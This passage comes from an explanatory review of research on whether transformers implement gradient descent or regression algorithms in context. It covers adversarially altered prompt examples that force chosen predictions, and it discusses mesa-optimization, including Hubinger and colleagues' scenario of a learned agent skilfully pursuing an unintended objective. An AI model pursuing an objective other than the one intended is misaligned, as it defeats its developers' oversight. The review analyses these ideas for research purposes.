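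| Training range | Error at σ = 1 | Error at σ = 10 | Error at σ = 1, relative to training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 27.06 | 0.002% |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.013% |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.011% |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,093 | 0.020% |

By this measure, the three wider ranges give almost the same accuracy. In the widest one, squared labels average about 11 million, so an error of 2,218 hardly affects the training loss. Much of the trade-off comes from using a loss that measures absolute error. Least squares has no such trade-off because its rounding errors shrink with the labels.

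### Altering examples to force a prediction

In 2024, Anwar and colleagues altered a few of the 40 noiseless examples in a 20-dimensional prompt to force a prediction of their choice. If two predictors run the same algorithm, an alteration that skews one's prediction should skew the other's in the same way.

They first prove that one altered example is enough to control a single layer of linear attention. Under the training conditions of Zhang and colleagues, the layer's prediction always has the form

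ŷ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀWx_query

for some matrix W. Each example contributes one term, and nothing limits the size of a term. To force the prediction t by changing only the first label, one solves for that label:

y₁ = (nt − Σ_{i≥2} yᵢ xᵢᵀWx_query) / (x₁ᵀWx_query).

With Gaussian inputs, the denominator is nonzero with probability 1. One can instead keep any nonzero label and replace the input with a suitable multiple of Wx_query. On the two-point prompt, one gradient step with η = 0.25 predicts 0.25·(y₁ + 2y₂), so raising the second label from 2 to 19.5 changes the prediction to 10.

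Least squares has the same weakness and needs a label of 18 in this example. The theorem therefore describes a property of methods that are linear in the labels, not of gradient descent alone. The altered examples are also far from typical. By a rough calculation for 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the altered label would be about 20 times as large as a typical one, or the altered input about four times as long.

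Anwar and colleagues used gradient descent on the prompt to find changes that would force a GPT-2 style network to make a chosen prediction. Changing one input was usually enough, but when only the labels could be changed, several changes were generally needed. This may reflect a weakness of the search rather than a difference between these networks and linear methods, because the search had similar trouble with least squares, where changing one label to a suitable value always works.

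They then tested whether alterations made for one predictor also work on another:

- **From one gradient step to transformers.** Alterations from the formula forced trained one-layer linear transformers almost exactly to the target. GPT-2 style networks of every depth made large errors on the same prompts but did not predict the target.
- **Between least squares and transformers.** The two disagreed more as the target moved away from the true answer. When the inputs were altered, the disagreement was much larger if the alterations had been made for the transformer. For altered labels this asymmetry mostly disappeared, except in networks with 12 or 16 layers.
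- **Between transformers.** Alterations carried over well between networks of 3 or 6 layers that differed only in their random seed. They carried over less and less well between larger networks, although these had similar accuracy on ordinary prompts.

The first result rules out a single gradient step, which was already an unlikely algorithm for a network with many layers. We would expect the asymmetry in the second result if the network approximates least squares and adds errors of its own. An alteration that makes least squares predict wrongly would then also make the network predict wrongly, but an alteration designed for the network may exploit an error that least squares does not share.

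Anwar and colleagues suggest that large networks may learn different algorithms when trained from different seeds. They acknowledge that the networks could instead be running one algorithm with different parameters, since the tests do not identify the mechanism. The search is optimized to find the changes that most easily shift one particular network's output, so it will tend to find that network's peculiarities even if all the networks treat ordinary prompts alike.

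Networks trained against three such altered examples per prompt became much harder to mislead, even when a prompt contained seven. These networks no longer behave like least squares or gradient descent, which a single altered label can always mislead.

### Training on a limited set of regression problems

If a network sees only a few weight vectors in training, it can memorize them instead of learning a general method. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues drew M weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution and used only these in training, with up to 16 noisy examples in 8 dimensions. The weighted average of the M vectors, described earlier, gives the lowest possible training loss, but ridge regression is best for new vectors from the same Gaussian distribution.

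With up to about 64 training vectors, an 8-layer network matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new vectors. As the number of training vectors grew, the network became more like ridge regression. Training on more prompts per vector made it more like the memorizing predictor below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, but more like ridge regression above that threshold, even on new vectors.

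This is better evidence for ridge regression than agreement after training on an unlimited supply of vectors, because here a different predictor would have a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues also tested a predictor that memorizes the training vectors and blurs each one by the best possible amount. It still did worse than the network on new vectors, so the network isn't simply storing the training vectors imprecisely.

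The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 vectors. Adding layers or width to that network raised the threshold. Weight decay, which penalizes large network weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same change from memorizing to generalizing in several settings, including linear regression. But the general solution can be temporary. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* describes networks that approximate ridge regression early in training and later switch to memorizing. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes two thresholds. The first arises because memorizing takes longer when there are more tasks, while the time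 the general mechanism takes to form barely changes. The second arises because the network can store only a limited number of tasks, which could explain why the threshold that Raventós and colleagues measured in small networks rose with network size.

The variety of the training weight vectors matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on weight vectors of length one in 10 dimensions, all within an angle φ of a fixed direction. When φ was below about 120°, the transformers did well only on directions like those in training. When φ was larger, they did about equally well on all directions, including the one opposite the fixed direction. With label noise, the change happened at about 135°.

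In 10 dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of any given one, and about 99% lie within 135°, so these angles exclude few directions. For the failures between 90° and 120°, the training set included −w for every missing weight vector w. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero all reverse their predictions when the labels change sign, so a network running any of them would do equally well on w and −w. The specialized networks therefore ran none of these algorithms, even though the labels were no larger than in training. They did beat least squares on short prompts by using what they had learned about likely weight vectors.

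### An algorithm that works only within a range

One explanation for the failures on large numbers is that the network does run an algorithm, but only for numbers of the size it was trained on. Ordinary programs also fail when numbers become too large to store. Many of the constructions also work only for numbers of limited size.

If a network is said to run an algorithm within a limited range of inputs, and that range is defined as wherever the network is accurate, the claim can never be wrong, and every good approximation counts as an algorithm. *The Illusion of Replacement* instead interprets failures on prompts unlike the training data as a sign of memorization. Literal memorization cannot explain why networks trained on enough weight vectors succeed on new ones. A more plausible explanation is that the network has learned an approximation, a function fitted to the right answers on typical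 prompts without any of the algorithm's intermediate steps.

Tests within the training range can help distinguish a network that runs a method from one that approximates it. Reversing the signs of the labels or shrinking them creates no large numbers, and if a network runs a method that is linear in the labels, its predictions should change sign or shrink by the same factor. In the experiments of Garg and colleagues, dividing the regression weights by three left an error of only 0.0012, so their network came close to passing. A good approximation could also pass if training included such prompts.

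A stricter test is to predict the failures in advance. Gradient descent with step size η diverges once the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX exceeds 2/η, so a step size fitted to ordinary prompts also predicts where the method should diverge. Von Oswald and colleagues made roughly this comparison for linear attention and found good agreement. The tests of softmax networks described here compared them with least squares, kernel methods or a single gradient step, but not with an iterative method with fitted constants. These tests show that the networks do not follow least squares far outside the training range, but do not establish which method, if any, the networks follow inside it.

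The activations could provide more direct evidence. Suppose researchers find the layer where a network forms its estimate of the regression weights, and confirm on ordinary prompts that changing this estimate changes the prediction as it should. They could then scale up the labels until the predictions flatten. If the estimate kept growing in proportion to the labels, the algorithm would still be running and only the later layers would have failed. If the estimate flattened too, they could find the step where the failure began and check whether the algorithm's known limits predict a failure there.

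## Claims about language models and learned optimizers

The one-layer result on linear regression led von Oswald and colleagues to a much broader claim, their Hypothesis 1. They hypothesize that transformers trained on auto-regressive tasks learn in context by gradient-based optimization of an inner loss constructed from the data in the prompt. In an auto-regressive task, the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Language models are trained this way, and von Oswald and colleagues suggest that in-context learning in these models arises through similar mechanisms.

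The experiments cover far less than claims about language models do, since they used small networks, simple regression problems and a training loss that counted only the final query. The networks also matched gradient descent less closely when they had standard components. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process, and say that gradient descent may be one of many methods behind in-context learning.

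*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* also tests nonlinear functions. If a feed-forward network m transforms the inputs before the attention layer, a gradient step in that layer fits a linear model to the transformed inputs m(x). The paper reports training such a network on sine waves and comparing it with a control whose attention weights were fixed to the gradient descent construction. The two networks produced similar curves before and after the attention layer. The feed-forward layers of a language model could likewise supply features for attention to fit. But researchers would have to find out which features and which loss the model uses before they could make the same comparison.

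### Whether a few gradient steps make an optimizer

Von Oswald and colleagues also call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, an AI safety paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches network weights. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer. Its objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the training loss.

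Under this definition, a system is an optimizer because of its internal structure, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, since its designer did the searching. A network's accurate predictions therefore can't show that it is an optimizer.

There is a good case for calling a network that runs gradient descent a learned optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, and one of their examples is a planning network with gradient descent built into it. A linear attention network that takes several gradient steps moves through a space of regression weights, and each well-chosen step lowers the squared error on the context examples. The label slots of its tokens hold the current residuals, whose squares add up to that error. The network learned this procedure in training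 rather than having it programmed in.

The argument against calling this a search is that the network applies the same few sums and products to every prompt. It never calculates the squared error, compares candidates, rejects a bad step or continues until the fit is good enough. With one layer and zero starting weights, the whole computation is a weighted sum of the example labels, and calling it a search tells us nothing more about it.

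Some of these objections would also exclude ordinary gradient descent. A program that solves least squares by gradient descent doesn't have to calculate the loss either, and it may stop after a fixed number of steps, but people still call it an optimization algorithm. The definition also excludes a network that computes the least-squares solution from a closed formula, because it does no searching, even though it reaches a lower squared error than a network that takes three gradient steps.

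A network whose layers have been shown to take many steps probably meets the definition, while a single layer is a borderline case. Neither has the features that make mesa-optimization a safety concern. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that competently pursue an objective nobody intended. Here the search covers only a few regression weights, and its result is one number. The inner and outer objectives differ because the inner loss measures the fit to the context examples and the training loss measures the error on the query. On the two-point prompt, for example, minimizing the inner loss gives 2 even when noise makes the ridge prediction of 1.3 the better guess. This difference only makes predictions less accurate, and training can reduce it by learning a penalty or stopping the descent early. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system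 to have a coherent objective.

### Networks trained to predict sequences

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues moved closer to the way language models train. Their networks predict every next observation in a sequence generated by

sₜ₊₁ = Wsₜ + noise,

with a new random orthogonal matrix W for each sequence. Nothing in the sequence separates inputs from labels, so a network that estimates W by regression has to pair up consecutive observations itself.

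The first layer of the trained softmax networks prepares the data for this. Each token attends to itself and its predecessor, and a linear probe can recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the layer's output. When the observations reveal only part of the system's state, the best predictor needs several earlier observations, and the first layer collects them. Language models have a similar copying step in their induction heads, which are two-layer circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

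To study the later layers, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention networks on tokens that already contained the pairs. A single layer learned one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer network, the weights had such a regular block structure that 16 numbers per head could replace 3,200 with hardly any loss of accuracy. Von Oswald and colleagues found the resulting formula convoluted and could not match it exactly to their Neumann-series construction for ridge regression, so they used probes. From layer to layer, the probes got better at recovering both the next observation and the current observation multiplied by the inverse matrix from ridge regression. We would expect this if the network improves the conditioning while it fits.

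The same probes worked on standard softmax networks. Networks with three and seven attention layers had nearly the same error as three and seven steps of the construction, whose settings were tuned for accuracy, not for resemblance to the networks. Von Oswald and colleagues also replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the observations had many dimensions, replacing any layer but the first made little difference. An induction head relies on a strongly nonlinear softmax in its second layer to pick out the best match, so these networks are probably not just looking up similar observations.

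These results don't establish which algorithm the softmax networks run, because several methods would give similar predictions, as in the regression experiments. Von Oswald and colleagues did not test whether altering the quantities their probes detected would change the predictions accordingly. They also acknowledge that their sequences, which consist of continuous vectors and lack the deep hierarchical structure of language, are far from language data.

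The networks' failure on ordinary regression prompts gives more specific evidence. Von Oswald and colleagues gave them prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, and so on. A network that pairs every token with the next one also treats y₁ as an input with label x₂, which adds a false pair between each example and the next. With standard Gaussian inputs and an orthogonal W, the false pairs contribute nothing on average to the products of inputs and labels, but they double the matrix that least squares inverts. As the prompt grows, the estimate therefore approaches W/2, and predictions approach half the correct size.

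The networks' predictions improved with more examples but stayed suboptimal, and the error rose briefly before it fell. Least squares on the same overlapping pairs had a similar error curve. Adding a separator token between examples and fine-tuning only that token improved the predictions considerably. Other researchers have seen the same early rise in error in language models. The proposed algorithm accounts for a particular mistake the networks make, which is better evidence that they use it than agreement on sequences where every good method gives the same answer.

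### Attention rewritten as fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea directly to language models. They start from a linear layer with weights W₀. Gradient descent on inputs x′ᵢ adds a product eᵢx′ᵢᵀ for each input, where eᵢ is the error signal multiplied by the negative step size. The trained layer then computes

(W₀ + Σᵢ eᵢx′ᵢᵀ)x = W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ(x′ᵢᵀx).

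The last sum is linear attention, with the error signals as values and the training inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues apply this identity in reverse. They drop the softmax from a language model's attention and separate the tokens of the context examples from the rest, which gives

(W_ZSL + Σᵢ (W_V x′ᵢ)(W_K x′ᵢ)ᵀ)q.

W_ZSL is the matrix that attention would apply to the query vector q if there were no examples. Dai and colleagues call the values W_V x′ᵢ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

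But linear attention has this form whatever its value vectors are. The added products in the first equation are gradient steps because the eᵢ come from a loss, while nothing in the second equation connects W_V x′ᵢ to a loss. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction makes this connection with a value matrix that computes the prediction error on each example. Without that connection, the argument shows only that context examples change what attention does to the query.

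The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore depends on measurements. Dai and colleagues tested GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights on six text classification datasets, using up to 32 context examples. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, in one pass through the context examples in the same order. Of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also answered 86% correctly in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. The two methods' changes to the attention outputs had average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23 respectively, compared with about zero for random changes.

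The first figures are weak evidence about the mechanism, because in-context learning was much more accurate than fine-tuning. On one dataset of film reviews, the smaller model reached 92.7% with in-context learning and 73.9% with fine-tuning. Almost any method that accurate would get right most of the examples that fine-tuning corrected. Random changes are also a weak baseline for the second measure, since two changes that both help with the same task are likely to have something in common.

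Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a further problem with Dai and colleagues' method, which scaled each attention output to length one before subtracting. This scaling makes unrelated changes look similar. For example, if two independent random changes are each √3 times as long as the original output, their similarity after scaling is 0.25, higher than either of Dai and colleagues' averages. Without the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

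Deutch and colleagues then repeated the comparison on models with random weights, which cannot learn in context. They also measured how similar the changes in attention weights were, whereas Dai and colleagues had compared the weights themselves.

| Dataset | Attention outputs, trained | Attention outputs, untrained | Attention weights, trained | Attention weights, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
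| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models have similarity scores at least as high as trained ones. On average, this is true for attention outputs but not for attention weights, where the trained model averages 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. Most of that gap comes from SST5. Even so, similarity scores that a random network can nearly match are poor evidence for a learned algorithm.

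In-context learning can't be ordinary fine-tuning, because the gradient for one layer depends on all the layers after it, which a forward pass has not yet reached. Deutch and colleagues tried a variant in which every layer makes its own prediction and learns only from its own error. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights, which is still low. Their criticism applies to the claim that context examples act like fine-tuning the language model itself. Their measurements don't test von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerns a much smaller model, such as a vector of regression weights that exists only in the activations.

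### Tests on a pretrained language model

Shen and colleagues criticize both versions. Their main objection is that researchers trained the regression networks specifically to learn in context. Every training prompt was a list of labelled pairs from the same family of tasks, but language models learn from text that seldom looks like this. The sequence-prediction experiments only partly address this objection, because their sequences also came from one simple family.

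They also compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. At LLaMA's token width, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while far fewer of LLaMA's own entries are close to zero. This objection is weaker because rotating the coordinates of all tokens would fill the constructed matrices with nonzero entries without changing what the layer computes, and because a language model might use only a few of its heads for regression.

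Another argument is based on the order of the examples, which doesn't affect gradient descent on their average loss. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news articles with topic labels in ten different orders. Its predictions varied more than those of the same model after fine-tuning, even with order-sensitive optimizers. This rules out exact equivalence with gradient descent on all the examples at once, and also with least squares, ridge regression and every other method that ignores order. But a transformer with a causal mask could approximate any of these methods and still be somewhat sensitive to order.

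Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for 200 passes on the same one to eight examples that it received in context. They trained either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer, and compared the results with in-context learning on four datasets. In-context learning was usually more accurate. The model's ten most probable next tokens also changed more when fine-tuning replaced in-context learning than when the in-context examples were reordered.

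The overlap is hard to interpret because, in a control experiment, models fine-tuned by gradient descent with different learning rates and for different lengths of time mostly had little overlap with one another too. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network for a smaller model that the context might update.

The difference in accuracy is more informative. Fine-tuning on 8 news articles gave an accuracy of 42%, and it took 512 articles to reach 69%. Shen and colleagues suggest that in-context learning recognizes the task from the examples and then uses knowledge the model already has. Eight articles can indicate which familiar task to perform, though they are too few to teach a network to read. In linear regression, by contrast, only the prompt contains information about its particular w. Recognizing a familiar task is closer to what regression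 networks do when they have trained on only a few weight vectors and choose among stored solutions.

### Context as a change of weights

More recent work describes the effect of context as a change in the network's weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider a transformer block, in which attention passes its output to a feed-forward layer whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for the query alone and a′ the output with context. Then

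Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, with ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖².

The context therefore has the same effect as adding ΔW to the weights. For example, if W is the identity, a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 2), then ΔW has a 2 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. Dherin and colleagues stress that the network never performs this update but produces the same output as if it had.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the identity to every token position, later blocks and layer normalization, and confirm it on small regression transformers. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) derives an exact version for blocks like those in Google's Gemma language models.

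The identity holds for any prompt, even one without examples, and it still holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. It also holds for any weights, including random ones, so it can't explain why trained transformers learn from examples and untrained ones don't. The update depends on the query through a and a′, so a different query generally needs a different ΔW. In regression, the same weight vector w is used for every query, which is why we can say that a method has learned something from the examples.

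Dherin and colleagues also express the updates from successive tokens as gradient descent, but they point out that this is always possible. Any sequence Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + Gᵢ is gradient descent with step size h if the loss at step i is −trace(GᵢᵀW)/h. This loss is defined from an update that has already happened, so it cannot predict the next one. They recover a gradient step on the squared error of the examples only under stronger assumptions, with linear attention and suitable weights.

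Dherin and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence beyond the algebra. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit updates pointed in similar directions to the gradients from fine-tuning on the same examples. They also fitted a single ΔW to as many as 100 queries with the same context and applied it to new queries. In a one-layer network, the error on new queries fell as they fitted ΔW to more queries. This tests how much of the context's effect is common to all queries, and in a language model it would be a more useful measurement than checking the identity.

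*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) describes a similar correspondence with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm for learning from rewards. For prompts that contain a model's earlier outputs and their scores, Kaneko and Baldwin construct attention weights that combine the outputs much as REINFORCE does. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. *MesaNet* (2025) builds a least-squares solver into the layers of a language model. Those layers run the solver by design, so they are not evidence about what standard transformers learn.

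### Numerical regression by language models

Language models can also receive regression problems as text, which allows a more direct comparison with the small networks. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 pretrained models prompts with 50 numerical examples and asked for the next output. In one test, only one of three input variables affected the output. The table shows the mean absolute errors.

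| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Claude 3 Opus came close to the best possible result. The prompts gave inputs to two decimal places, and the relevant coefficient averaged 50, so rounding the query alone causes a typical error of about 0.125. The best models also did well on several nonlinear functions, including new ones unlikely to be in their training data, but they struggled with functions generated by random neural networks.

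These results show that a model trained on text can do regression accurately, so Shen and colleagues' point about training does not rule out a regression algorithm in language models. But the results don't identify the algorithm. In the test above, a model could find the variable that matters and divide an output by it, without gradient descent or a matrix inverse. The models' explanations don't settle the question, because Vacareanu and colleagues found that they sometimes didn't match the predicted numbers.

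The wording of a prompt can also influence the method a model uses. The prompts in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) include a sentence saying that the outputs may contain noise. A model could respond by fitting the examples less closely, as ridge regression does with a larger penalty. Researchers could test this by changing only that sentence and measuring which ridge penalty best matches the model's predictions.

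### The cost of a wrong label

A claim that a network runs a particular algorithm implies predictions about when the network will fail. If it solves least squares, doubling all its inputs should do no harm, but if it runs gradient descent with a fixed step size, doubling them may make it diverge. Someone who assumed the wrong algorithm would test for the wrong failures. For instance, altered examples designed to mislead one step of gradient descent did not have the intended effect on GPT-2-style networks, so a defence that assumes this algorithm might miss the alterations that do work.

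A wrong description of a model's computation can also mislead people about its objective. If a language model only minimized a loss on its context examples, people could check much of what it will do by checking those examples. But if the examples mainly select a task that the model learned in training, harmless-looking examples could select behaviour that none of them shows. The opposite mistake is to search for a hidden objective in a network that only computes a weighted sum of labels.

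Calling a network a learned optimizer affects what kind of failure to expect on unfamiliar inputs. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might skilfully seek out other red objects, because it had learned to pursue redness instead of doors. When softmax regression networks receive numbers far larger than those in training, their predictions flatten or become erratic, which looks like a loss of ability and gives no sign of a different objective. A developer who expected a network to pursue the wrong goal skilfully could miss one that had stopped calculating correctly.
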